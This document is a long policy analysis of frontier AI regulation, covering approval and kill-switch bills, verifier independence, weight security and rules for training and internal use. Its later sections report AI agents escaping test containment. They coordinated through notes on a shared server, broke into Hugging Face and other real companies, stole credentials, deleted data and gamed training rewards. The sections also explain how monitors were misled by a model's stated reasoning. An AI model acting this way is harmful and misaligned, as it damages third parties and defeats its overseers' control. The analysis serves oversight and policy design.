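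The bill's standard for "acceptable" safety is loose. According to a summary from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, a model's expected benefits have to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that would bring $200 billion in benefits but had a one-in-ten chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would pass, because the expected damage is $100 billion. Verifiers would also have to estimate benefits, which specialists in dangerous capabilities are not especially qualified to do. A separate limit on the chance of catastrophe would be safer and easier for them to apply.

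Verifiers would have mixed incentives under the July text. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, but not if it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This gives verifiers a reason to report problems. But the developer chooses and pays the verifier, and people harmed in a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct. Some protection from lawsuits is reasonable, because few organisations would take the job if one mistake could bankrupt them, but it makes the government's checks on verifiers more important.

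The revision that Trahan summarised on 19 November 2026 would guarantee evaluators access, have the government assign them, and require them to recommend corrections. The July text already provided for access and recommendations, so government assignment is the biggest change, and the one that the Gujarat experiment most directly supports. Assignment would work best if the government also set the fee and collected it from the developer, since an evaluator that negotiates its pay with the company still has a reason to please it.

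Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, praised the original version's "strong auditing provisions" and asked for further improvements in a statement that Capitol Releases reproduced.

### Scarce evaluators, trade secrets and security

The five companies in the top tier would need only 30 evaluators between them if each had a team as large as METR's at Anthropic. But the work takes rare skills, and the developers are trying to hire the same people. METR already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a mistake in its methods could affect the assessment of both. The FRONTIER Act allows for the shortage by letting verifiers subcontract specialised work, and by starting the verification duty only a year after the government licenses an organisation with room for a client. The act also has the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, report every year on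 whether there are enough verifiers and how independent they are.

Companies are also trying to increase the supply of evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and acknowledges that evaluators' access has no standards yet and their funding has no settled system. The money could train many more evaluators. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so its independence is less clear than that of a nonprofit that does no such work. A public fund paid for by all frontier developers could expand the field without tying evaluators to one company.

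Trade secrets are a good reason to withhold information from the public, but a much weaker one for withholding it from the government. The July text allows developers to remove trade secrets and security details from published assessments, but they must describe what they removed and why. Officials could read the full version on request and review redactions they considered excessive. Under rules like these, Anthropic could have kept its research methods from competitors while government experts checked the evidence behind METR's conclusions.

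Every evaluator with deep access is another person a spy could bribe or hack. The bill would let developers require yearly auditors to read documents on site and limit the notes they take. Security rules for licensed verifiers must be "narrowly tailored", and the verifier's report must describe any serious limit on access. That is a sensible safeguard, because a developer could otherwise use security as an excuse to hide unfavourable evidence.

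Evaluators can also cause accidents. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* that models had acted beyond the intended limits of hacking tests at two outside testing partners. An organisation that tests models with their safeguards lowered needs containment about as strong as the developer's own, and a licensing agency should inspect that containment before the organisation receives a model.

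## Who can stop a release, and on what grounds

An evaluator's warning protects people only if the developer acts on it or an authority can make the developer act. Some laws give officials no say over a release, while others prohibit a release until officials approve it. Much of the difference is that if the authority does nothing, the developer can release the model under the first kind of law but not under the second.

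| Option | What triggers it | Who decides | What has to be shown | If the authority does nothing | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and proceed | A planned release | The developer | The developer publishes its reports | The release goes ahead at once | Nothing to appeal |
| Notify and wait | A planned release | The developer, after a fixed wait | The developer gives notice and access | The release goes ahead when the wait ends | Little to appeal |
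| Release unless an authority objects | A planned release | The authority, by a deadline | The authority shows that the model is unsafe | The release goes ahead at the deadline | Court |
| Correction order | A breach or a particular danger | The authority | The authority identifies the fault and the remedy | The model stays available | Hearing, then court |
| Emergency shutdown | An incident or an imminent disaster | A senior official | The official gives preliminary evidence | The model stays available | After the order takes effect |
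| Prior approval | A planned release | The authority | The developer shows that the model is safe enough | The model stays unreleased | Against a refusal or a delay |

California and New York require a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model, but no official has to read the report before the release.

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would require CAISI to evaluate each model before release, and developers to give notice and wait for the evaluation. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed the deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that the rule would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. If CAISI could finish 10 evaluations a year and developers released 20 models, half would come out without a completed evaluation.

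According to Stan, the Senate duty-of-care draft would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block certain models it considered unsafe, and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court. The negotiators (Senate majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar) had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. An authority that has to build its own case needs evidence that the developer mostly holds, so the secretary's proposed power to demand proof of reasonable precautions may matter as much as the power to block.

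In the EU, a developer does not need the AI Office's permission to release a model. The Commission, acting through the AI Office, can require changes if a developer breaks the AI Act's rules, or if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, though a recall does little about weights that people have already downloaded. It may first open a dialogue with the developer and make any resulting promises legally binding. The Act sets no deadline for these steps, and the model stays on the market in the meantime. The developer has a right to be heard and can challenge a decision in the EU's courts.

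The revised FRONTIER Act would also provide for correction orders. Its text was still unpublished in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026), so outsiders cannot yet tell how strong these orders would be.

China requires something close to prior approval for AI services that could influence public opinion, which includes most public chatbots. The company first assesses its service against a national standard, using a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In random samples, the service must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should not answer and no more than 5 percent of harmless ones. The company then applies to the provincial cyberspace office, which reviews the application and forwards it to the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The process often takes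 months, and the company waits until the regulator accepts the filing. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed it. Companies can in principle appeal under general administrative law, but few would want to sue a regulator whose goodwill they need for their next product.

### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The July version of the FRONTIER Act contains the most detailed emergency power in any of the federal proposals. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan defines as a present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The full text, also from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, sets out the procedure:

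1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and lasts up to 45 days.
3. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide, and must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
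4. The secretary can follow up with a final order, which requires a written finding and expires after 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

An order can be much narrower than a shutdown. It might cover only certain customers or uses, or let the model return once the developer adds a particular safeguard. It also covers altered versions of the model and later models trained largely on its output, so a developer could not escape it by distilling a blocked model into a smaller one. But it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so someone unconnected to them who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

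The main weakness of the FRONTIER Act's emergency power is the word "imminent". In August 2026, OpenAI was uncertain whether Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold. Under prior approval, that uncertainty would have been a reason to wait. Under the Act, the secretary would have needed evidence of a present or impending catastrophe, and an inconclusive test does not provide it. Emergency powers are suited to dangers that have already been found, but they are a poor substitute for a rule about what developers must show before release.

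The SAFE AI Act would also give the commerce secretary emergency powers, but its sponsors have not yet published the bill text that will determine the limits on those powers.

### The kill-switch bill

Under the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the Department of Homeland Security would require operators of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to cut off users, stop a model from answering and shut it down. If a "covered incident" occurred, the homeland security secretary could order any of these steps after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

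A covered incident occurs if, outside structured testing, a system:

- sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down
- causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage through conduct that its developer or operator did not intend
- hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Read literally, the last item could cover a coding agent that reorganises files nobody asked it to touch. Preventing a shutdown over a trivial fault would depend on the bill's requirement that the government's response be "proportionate".

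The developer has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The developer also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. Unlike the FRONTIER Act's orders, these orders have no expiry date, so a shutdown could continue without anyone having to justify it again.

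Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower. It lets the secretary act only after an incident, so it could not stop the first release of a dangerous model. It also covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. A model released in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so it might not be covered until 2028 unless officials counted its predecessors as the same technology. The bill lets the department revise these definitions every year, which could close the gap.

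The bill might not cover the breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the Hugging Face incident began during a structured test and involved an unreleased model. Lawyers could dispute whether the bill's exception for testing applies, because its definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment and the agent had left it. But the model would probably fall outside the bill anyway, because an unreleased model has no customers or revenue. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends. If it doesn't, he will be well placed to revive the bill as chair of the House Democratic caucus, a post he takes up in January.

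### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarised its terms. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Outside evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department.

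These thresholds are close to the FRONTIER Act's, but the procedure is very different. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explained that the department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and could not rely on the evaluators' findings alone. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

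The draft seems much weaker than the aviation system to which Amodei compared his June proposal, because developers could deploy a model until a judge stopped them.

How hard it would be to win a court case to block a release depends on how likely the harm has to be. Suppose one model in 100 has a catastrophic ability, and a test flags 80 percent of those models but also 5 percent of harmless ones. A flagged model then has about a 14 percent chance of being dangerous. That is reason enough to require further checks before release, but a judge who asked whether the model was more likely than not to cause a catastrophe would allow the release. A statute that relies on courts should therefore specify how likely the harm has to be and set that figure well below 50 percent.

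Anthropic has a reasonable argument for involving a judge. Hashim saw the draft as the work of a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted. A court would make it harder for officials to punish a company they disliked. But judges can protect developers without leaving a model available throughout the case. Under American merger law, for example, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days while officials decide whether to ask a court to stop it. An AI law could similarly delay a release for two weeks while the government prepared its case.

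After the backlash, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the draft's language on overriding state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some other criticisms.

### Licensing proposals since 2023

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was an unlikely early supporter of prior approval. On 16 May 2023 he told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety standards. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified at the same hearing, wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one for drugs. IBM's Christina Montgomery opposed a new agency and favoured rules for particular uses of AI.

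*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, argued that dangerous abilities can emerge unexpectedly, that developers have trouble preventing misuse after release, and that the abilities then spread quickly. It proposed safety standards, reporting duties that would let regulators see what developers were doing, and ways to enforce compliance, and it discussed licensing as one option for enforcement. It also warned that regulation could slow innovation and that companies might capture the regulator.

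Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who had led the May hearing, published a framework that September. They proposed that an independent body license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and developers of models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Anyone can now download models far more capable than GPT-4. A licensing threshold fixed at that level would have required officials to examine many models that turned out to be fairly harmless, which is a good reason to let an agency update the threshold.

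Two later U.S. Senate bills focused on national security and testing. *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, from December 2024, would have created a review office in the Commerce Department. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 testing bill counted publishing an open-source system as deployment, so a developer could not have avoided the tests by giving its model away. Congress passed neither bill.

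Altman had changed his mind by May 2025, when he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for the American lead in AI. The Trump administration's June 2026 executive order also rejected the idea, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). Most federal proposals since then would let the government stop a model without requiring developers to get its permission for every release. The main exception is Senator Cantwell's framework, which would require developers to wait for an independent audit before releasing a model.

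### Lessons from drugs and aircraft

In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 people in the United States. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. They could start selling it after 60 days unless the agency objected.

That deadline nearly let thalidomide onto the American market. The company applied in September 1960, and Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the clock each time. Meanwhile, doctors in Europe and Australia discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress required companies to get the FDA's approval for a drug and also to show that it worked.

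If an AI law sets a deadline for reviewing a model, the review period should start only when the developer's evidence is complete. A similar rule let Frances Kelsey keep the FDA's review of thalidomide open. Without it, a developer could submit too little evidence and wait for the deadline to pass. But officials could abuse the rule by repeatedly asking for more documents, so the law should limit how often they can restart the review period.

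Other features of drug approval fit AI badly. The FDA aims to complete a standard review in about ten months, and many frontier models have a successor by then. A drug company tests its product for a particular disease, but nobody can list everything people will do with a general-purpose model. The FDA can also draw on trials that compare patients who take the drug with patients who don't, while AI testers often have to infer from benchmarks what an attacker could achieve.

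The FAA generally takes even longer, five to nine years, to certify a new type of aircraft. But later changes to a certified design go through a shorter process. A similar rule for AI could require a full review of a new model and quicker checks of its updates, as long as the law specified which changes were large enough to need another full review.

The FAA also keeps the power to order repairs and ground aircraft it has approved. After the second 737 MAX crash on 10 March 2019, China grounded the aircraft the next day and the United States did so on 13 March. The American grounding lasted 20 months, until Boeing had fixed the software. Even a strict approval system needs correction orders and emergency powers, because reviewers will miss some faults. Grounding would not work for open weights because, unlike aircraft, anyone can copy them once they are published, so a review has to catch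 their dangers beforehand.

### When a delay is worth its cost

A review costs society the benefits it would have had if the model had come out sooner. Suppose those benefits are worth $100 million a day. A 60-day review then costs $6 billion. Suppose also that one model in 100 would cause a disaster if released, and that the review catches half of these models. It would prevent one disaster in every 200 reviews, so it pays for itself only if each disaster prevented would have cost more than $1.2 trillion. In general:

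break-even harm = (days of delay × benefit per day) ÷ (share of models that are dangerous × share of those that the review catches)

All these figures are illustrative, and the answer changes a great deal when one of them does:

| Change to the 60-day example | Break-even harm |
|---|---|
| No change | $1.2 trillion |
| The review takes 14 days and catches just as much | $280 billion |
| The developer's own testing would have taken 40 of the 60 days anyway | $400 billion |
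| Customers can use an older model that is four-fifths as valuable | $240 billion |
| Only one model in 1,000 is dangerous | $12 trillion |
| The review catches only one dangerous model in ten | $6 trillion |
| A rival soon releases an equivalent, so blocking the model prevents only 30 percent of the harm | $4 trillion |

The length of the delay is the easiest figure to control, and the share of dangerous models is the hardest to estimate because no frontier model has yet caused a catastrophe on this scale.

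Whether a review is worthwhile depends heavily on the type of harm it might prevent. The White House estimated that the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 caused about $10 billion in damage. A 60-day review would not be worthwhile for a single attack of that size even if every model were dangerous, because it would cost $6 billion and prevent an average of $5 billion in damage. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. If a model could cause an epidemic that costly, the same review would be worthwhile as long as more than about one model in 1,300 was dangerous. A model that helped criminals carry out 100 attacks like NotPetya would fall between these cases, with $1 trillion in damage.

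The last weeks of a long review are the hardest to justify. If reviewers catch 40 percent of dangerous models in 14 days and 50 percent in 60, the extra 46 days cost $4.6 billion per release, and reviewers catch only one more dangerous model in every 1,000 releases. The extra time would be worth the cost only if that model would have caused more than $4.6 trillion in harm.

Screening can lower the break-even figure while giving the most worrying models a longer review. Suppose every model goes through a three-day test, and only the tenth that look most worrying get a 60-day review. The average delay is nine days, which costs $900 million. If the test flags 80 percent of dangerous models and the full review catches half of those, the system catches 40 percent of dangerous models and breaks even at $225 billion, which is less than the figure for a 14-day review of every model.

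The calculation leaves out the effect on developers' behaviour. A company that expects a review may fix problems beforehand, so a review can prevent harm without blocking a release. The calculation also leaves out the chance that reviewers will wrongly hold back a safe model. If 5 percent of safe models had to wait another 60 days, the break-even figure would rise only from $1.2 trillion to about $1.26 trillion. Occasional false alarms therefore cost much less than a long wait for every model, so reviewers can be cautious about models that look dangerous if they clear the rest quickly.

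### Political misuse of the power

An official who can stop a release can use that power for purposes other than safety. The government could hold up a critic's model while a friendlier company launched its own, or demand that a chatbot speak more kindly of the president. With so much money at stake, a company might give in to a private threat, in which case no court would review it.

A government can pressure a company to restrict a model even when no law requires the company to comply, as happened when OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A formal power to restrict releases, with good safeguards, could protect companies better than informal requests do.

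The July text of the FRONTIER Act would make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any attempt to do so by another route. But this rule would not cover restrictions imposed for other reasons, so an administration could try to evade it by giving a different justification.

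The bill has other useful safeguards. The secretary must send every order to Congress within three days, publish final orders and explain any redactions, and lift an order once the developer meets its conditions. The secretary cannot issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts have materially changed.

Some of the protections are weaker than they look. The president appoints the commerce secretary, who has to consult the department's AI security chief but can overrule that official. The secretary also chooses the hearing officer, if there is one. The secretary has to prepare a technical assessment before making a formal finding only if the department has published relevant methods, so a secretary who wants more discretion has a reason not to publish any. A developer without a constitutional claim cannot go to court until the secretary issues a final order.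 An official could therefore block a launch for 45 days and let the order lapse before any judge reviewed the evidence.

Congress could fix much of this by letting a court review provisional orders within a few days and by requiring a technical assessment from career specialists or an independent panel. A judge could examine classified evidence in private. These changes would barely slow a genuine emergency order if it stayed in force during the review.

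Officials can also abuse the power by not using it, for instance when a politically connected company is about to release a dangerous model. Court review does not help then, because there is no blocking order to review. Under the July text, the secretary only has to consider a licensed verifier's warning of an imminent catastrophic risk. Requiring the secretary to answer each warning in writing within a few days, with a copy to Congress, would make it much harder to ignore one quietly.

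## Rules for training and internal use

A safety review at public release comes too late for earlier theft of the weights, accidents during testing, and whatever a model contributes to its successor while only the developer's staff can use it. That contribution is growing. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) reported that AI models now generate 80 percent of Anthropic's code, and that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's typical engineer produced eight times as much code a day as two years before. A faulty model that writes most of the code has many chances to pass its faults on to its successor, even if more code does not mean faster research.

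In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during the companies' own safety tests.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit software flaws. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that only a few staff used. OpenAI (2026) said in its first account that it had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It relied instead on an isolated environment where the agents could reach little except an internal server that supplied software packages.

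Agents had been misusing that server since May, according to OpenAI's later technical report. During training, some received tasks they could not complete without the internet. They began leaving each other notes on the server, and by 26 May some had used it to get online. An internal team noticed around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised there was no need to stop it. The server failed on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The company took the server offline, made repairs and resumed hacking tests on 7 July.

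The next day, agents reached the internet again. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their tasks, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into its production systems. They ran their own code on 41 of the company's data-processing workers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used other people's accounts on four other services. Hugging Face itself detected and contained the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own models until 20 July, after an alarm about separate activity inside its network.

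The ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. Training had sometimes rewarded agents that reached a goal by an unintended route, and agents took such routes more often as training went on.

A release rule would not have applied, because OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage. A rule requiring an isolated test environment might not have helped much either, since OpenAI thought it had one. The most useful rule would have required developers to stop testing when containment fails, and to restart only after someone outside the team has confirmed the repair. OpenAI had reason to stop in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, but it paused for only about two days. This is easier to see in hindsight, but OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some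 early signals.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that three Anthropic models had broken into real organisations. In September the company disclosed a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

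All four incidents happened during hacking exercises built by Irregular, an outside company. The instructions said the model was in a simulation without internet access, but it was online because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

| Model | What happened | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | It broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |
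| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, it attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It took credentials, reached several hundred rows of customer or business data and deleted records | No, although it recognised that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran within about an hour. It then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | No |
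| Internal research model | It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Yes, once it concluded that the target was real |

Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of test records afterwards. None of the three organisations in the July report had noticed the intrusion before Anthropic looked for it.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, but withdrew that judgement in September, saying it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. Researchers had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the target was real, and the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of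 the time. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not indicated a problem this severe.

A much simpler rule, a duty to verify before each test that the environment is cut off from the internet, would probably have prevented all four incidents. Anthropic believes that none of them would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. A law that requires more hacking tests without such a duty would create more opportunities for the same accident.

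### Security for model weights

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require developers to secure their whole development environment against threats from outside and inside the company. Developers would also have to publish a general description of their defences, give details to a government agency on request, and test the defences regularly.

A standard also has to specify which attackers the defences must withstand. In 2024 researchers at RAND, an American research institute, proposed five levels of security for weights, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most determined state operations. The EU Code's minimum, which requires protection against groups without state backing, is somewhere in the middle. That is too low for a model that foreign intelligence services badly want, but few companies could reach the top level quickly, and doing so would slow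 their research considerably. A law could require a moderate level now and set a date for reaching the next one.

Some protections are easy to specify, such as a limit on how much data can leave the computers that hold a model's weights. A model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. If those computers can send out only 20 gigabytes a day, a thief needs 100 days to copy the model over the network. Compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter would cut that to 25 days, which still gives the security team time to notice. The limit would not stop an employee from carrying out a disk, so a standard also has to restrict who has access to the weights.

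Developers now have to treat their own agents as possible intruders too. On 19 July, agents running another unreleased OpenAI model gained administrator control of part of the company's research network. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the danger of its models hacking their way out alongside the older danger of theft. The company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, cut the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the company's recent training delay also helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Even a company that is trying hard can evidently have many weaknesses, which is a good argument for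 regular outside testing of its defences.

### Containment during tests

Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted the FRONTIER Act to cover model containment after the Hugging Face incident and was pressing for a committee to take it up in September.

The rules Anthropic now asks outside testers to follow would be a reasonable starting point for such a clause. Under these rules, the test environment has no internet access by default, and testers verify this before every evaluation. They first have the model look for ways out of the environment, under close supervision. They also confirm that each task is solvable, state which systems the model may touch, and run a live monitor that ends the test if the model goes beyond those systems. Checking that tasks are solvable addresses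 one of the causes of the Hugging Face break-in.

Some tests need internet access, so a complete ban would be too simple. In August, Britain's AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately connected it to the internet. For tests like that, the law could require a list of permitted targets and a monitor that can block access to everything else. Government testers should have to follow the same rules as private ones.

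Testers can also leave more safeguards on. OpenAI found that using the instructions and software from its consumer product could reduce its models' tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Tests of maximum hacking ability require the filters to be off, but developers can usually keep the instructions that tell the model to stay within bounds.

Strict containment slows research, as OpenAI acknowledged when it tightened its controls after the incident. A company in a close race will therefore be tempted to relax its controls once public attention fades. A statute should probably require at least two independent barriers and a stop after any breach, and let an agency write and update the technical details.

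### Monitoring internal agents

A developer may have thousands of agents writing code and running experiments at once, far more than its staff can watch. Anthropic's search of old transcripts gives an idea of the scale. A first automated pass picked out 9.2 million for closer examination. At five minutes each, a person would need more than 380 working years to review them, so Anthropic had Claude review them instead.

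When one model monitors another, the monitored model's reasoning can mislead the monitor. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the records of the incidents, those that read a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 attack, because that reasoning led them to treat the target as simulated. Monitors that ran live and could block actions caught this kind of behaviour reliably. A legal duty to monitor agents should therefore cover their actions as well as their explanations, and at least one monitor should not see the explanations.

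Someone must also act on the alarms. OpenAI's tool worked on 27 June, but the people who received the alarm let the run continue. A rule could list the alarms that stop a run automatically, such as those for unexpected internet access, and require a senior person outside the project to approve a restart. Some alarms would be false, but a run that stops unnecessarily can start again the next day.

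### Notice and assessment before internal use

California already regulates internal use to some extent. Under SB 53, a large developer's safety framework has to describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer also has to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It does not have to finish an assessment before staff begin using a model, so they could use it for weeks before the state learns about it.

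The EU's rules depend more on whether the developer plans to sell the model. The AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A developer that follows the Code must assess risks throughout the development of any model it intends to release, and protect the weights against insiders, including a model copying itself out. Most of these duties probably don't apply to a research model that never leaves the company, like the main one in the Hugging Face incident, although it may be more dangerous than the products they cover.

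The risk-assessment requirement in Amodei's November proposal would close much of this gap, because it would apply to training and internal use even if the company never released the model. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) supports the requirement, along with mandatory testing and embedded evaluators.

It is hard to choose the moment that should trigger the assessment. A rule that applied when a model became available to the whole company would have missed OpenAI's research model, which only a few people used. A better trigger would be the first time a model can run code or use tools outside the systems built for training and testing it, regardless of who is in charge of the model. Even that would have come after OpenAI's first warning signs, since agents were already misusing the package server during training. The assessment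 before training therefore has to cover containment too, and the developer should have to revise that assessment if the model does something it ruled out.

A simple notice requirement would be less burdensome. The developer would tell an agency that internal use had begun and share its early test results, and the agency could ask questions or send evaluators. Notice alone would not stop a careless company, but officials can hardly regulate internal models they do not know exist.

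### Power over training runs

Amodei's proposed blocking power would extend to training and internal use, under a defined administrative process. Lifland supports it but expects disputes over judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is immature.

Stopping a training run is practical because developers save checkpoints and can usually resume where they stopped or go back to an earlier point. On 25 July OpenAI halted all work, including training, on the research model and on other models derived from it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause its own training. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model was gaming its rewards.

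Officials would find it harder to know when to order a halt. During a training run, the developer can measure how often the model cheats or probes its environment, and some evidence suggests these are useful warning signs. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that were open to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its test environment and attack outside systems. The same model before that training did not misbehave to the same degree, nor did several of Anthropic's public models.

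Flawed training tasks are common even at a company that looks for them. Anthropic froze changes to its tasks for about a month in the spring and flagged more than 10 percent of them for problems. A power to stop training would work best if it were tied to findings like these. The developer would measure cheating and escape attempts during training, show evaluators the results, and pause if the rate rose above a preset level. OpenAI discovered most of the rising trend in its own model only when it later reviewed old training records.

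### Waiting periods for AI that improves AI

The remaining proposals would slow recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. People still direct this process, but Amodei thinks models may soon be able to build their successors without human intervention or understanding. He proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which developers could not use a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to help improve future frontier models. An agency could extend the period. Anthropic has begun its own trial, in which it will not use a new frontier model for such research during the first 14 days after training.

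A 60-day wait does not delay progress by 60 days, because researchers carry on with the older model. If research goes *g* times as fast with the new model, then *W* days of work with the old one achieve what would have taken *W*/*g* days with the new one. The time lost is:

delay = W × (1 − 1/g)

| Wait | New model makes research 1.25 times as fast | 1.5 times | Twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3 days | 5 days | 7 days |
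| 60 days | 12 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 18 days | 30 days | 45 days |

The developer therefore loses little by waiting unless the new model is much better at research, which is when evaluators most need the time.

Lifland estimated the effect with a more elaborate model, assuming that a 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement. In the model, this wait delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait delayed them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and Lifland considers even the longer wait too short. The AI Futures Project also favours limits on how much computing power companies use for AI research, which would slow work with both old and new models.

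The mathematician Olle Häggström is much harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he multiplied 14 days by six generations of models and got 84 days, which he considered hopelessly inadequate against a risk of extinction. His calculation assumes no progress during each wait. If each model made research 1.5 times as fast as the last, the total would be only 28 days, which would strengthen his case.

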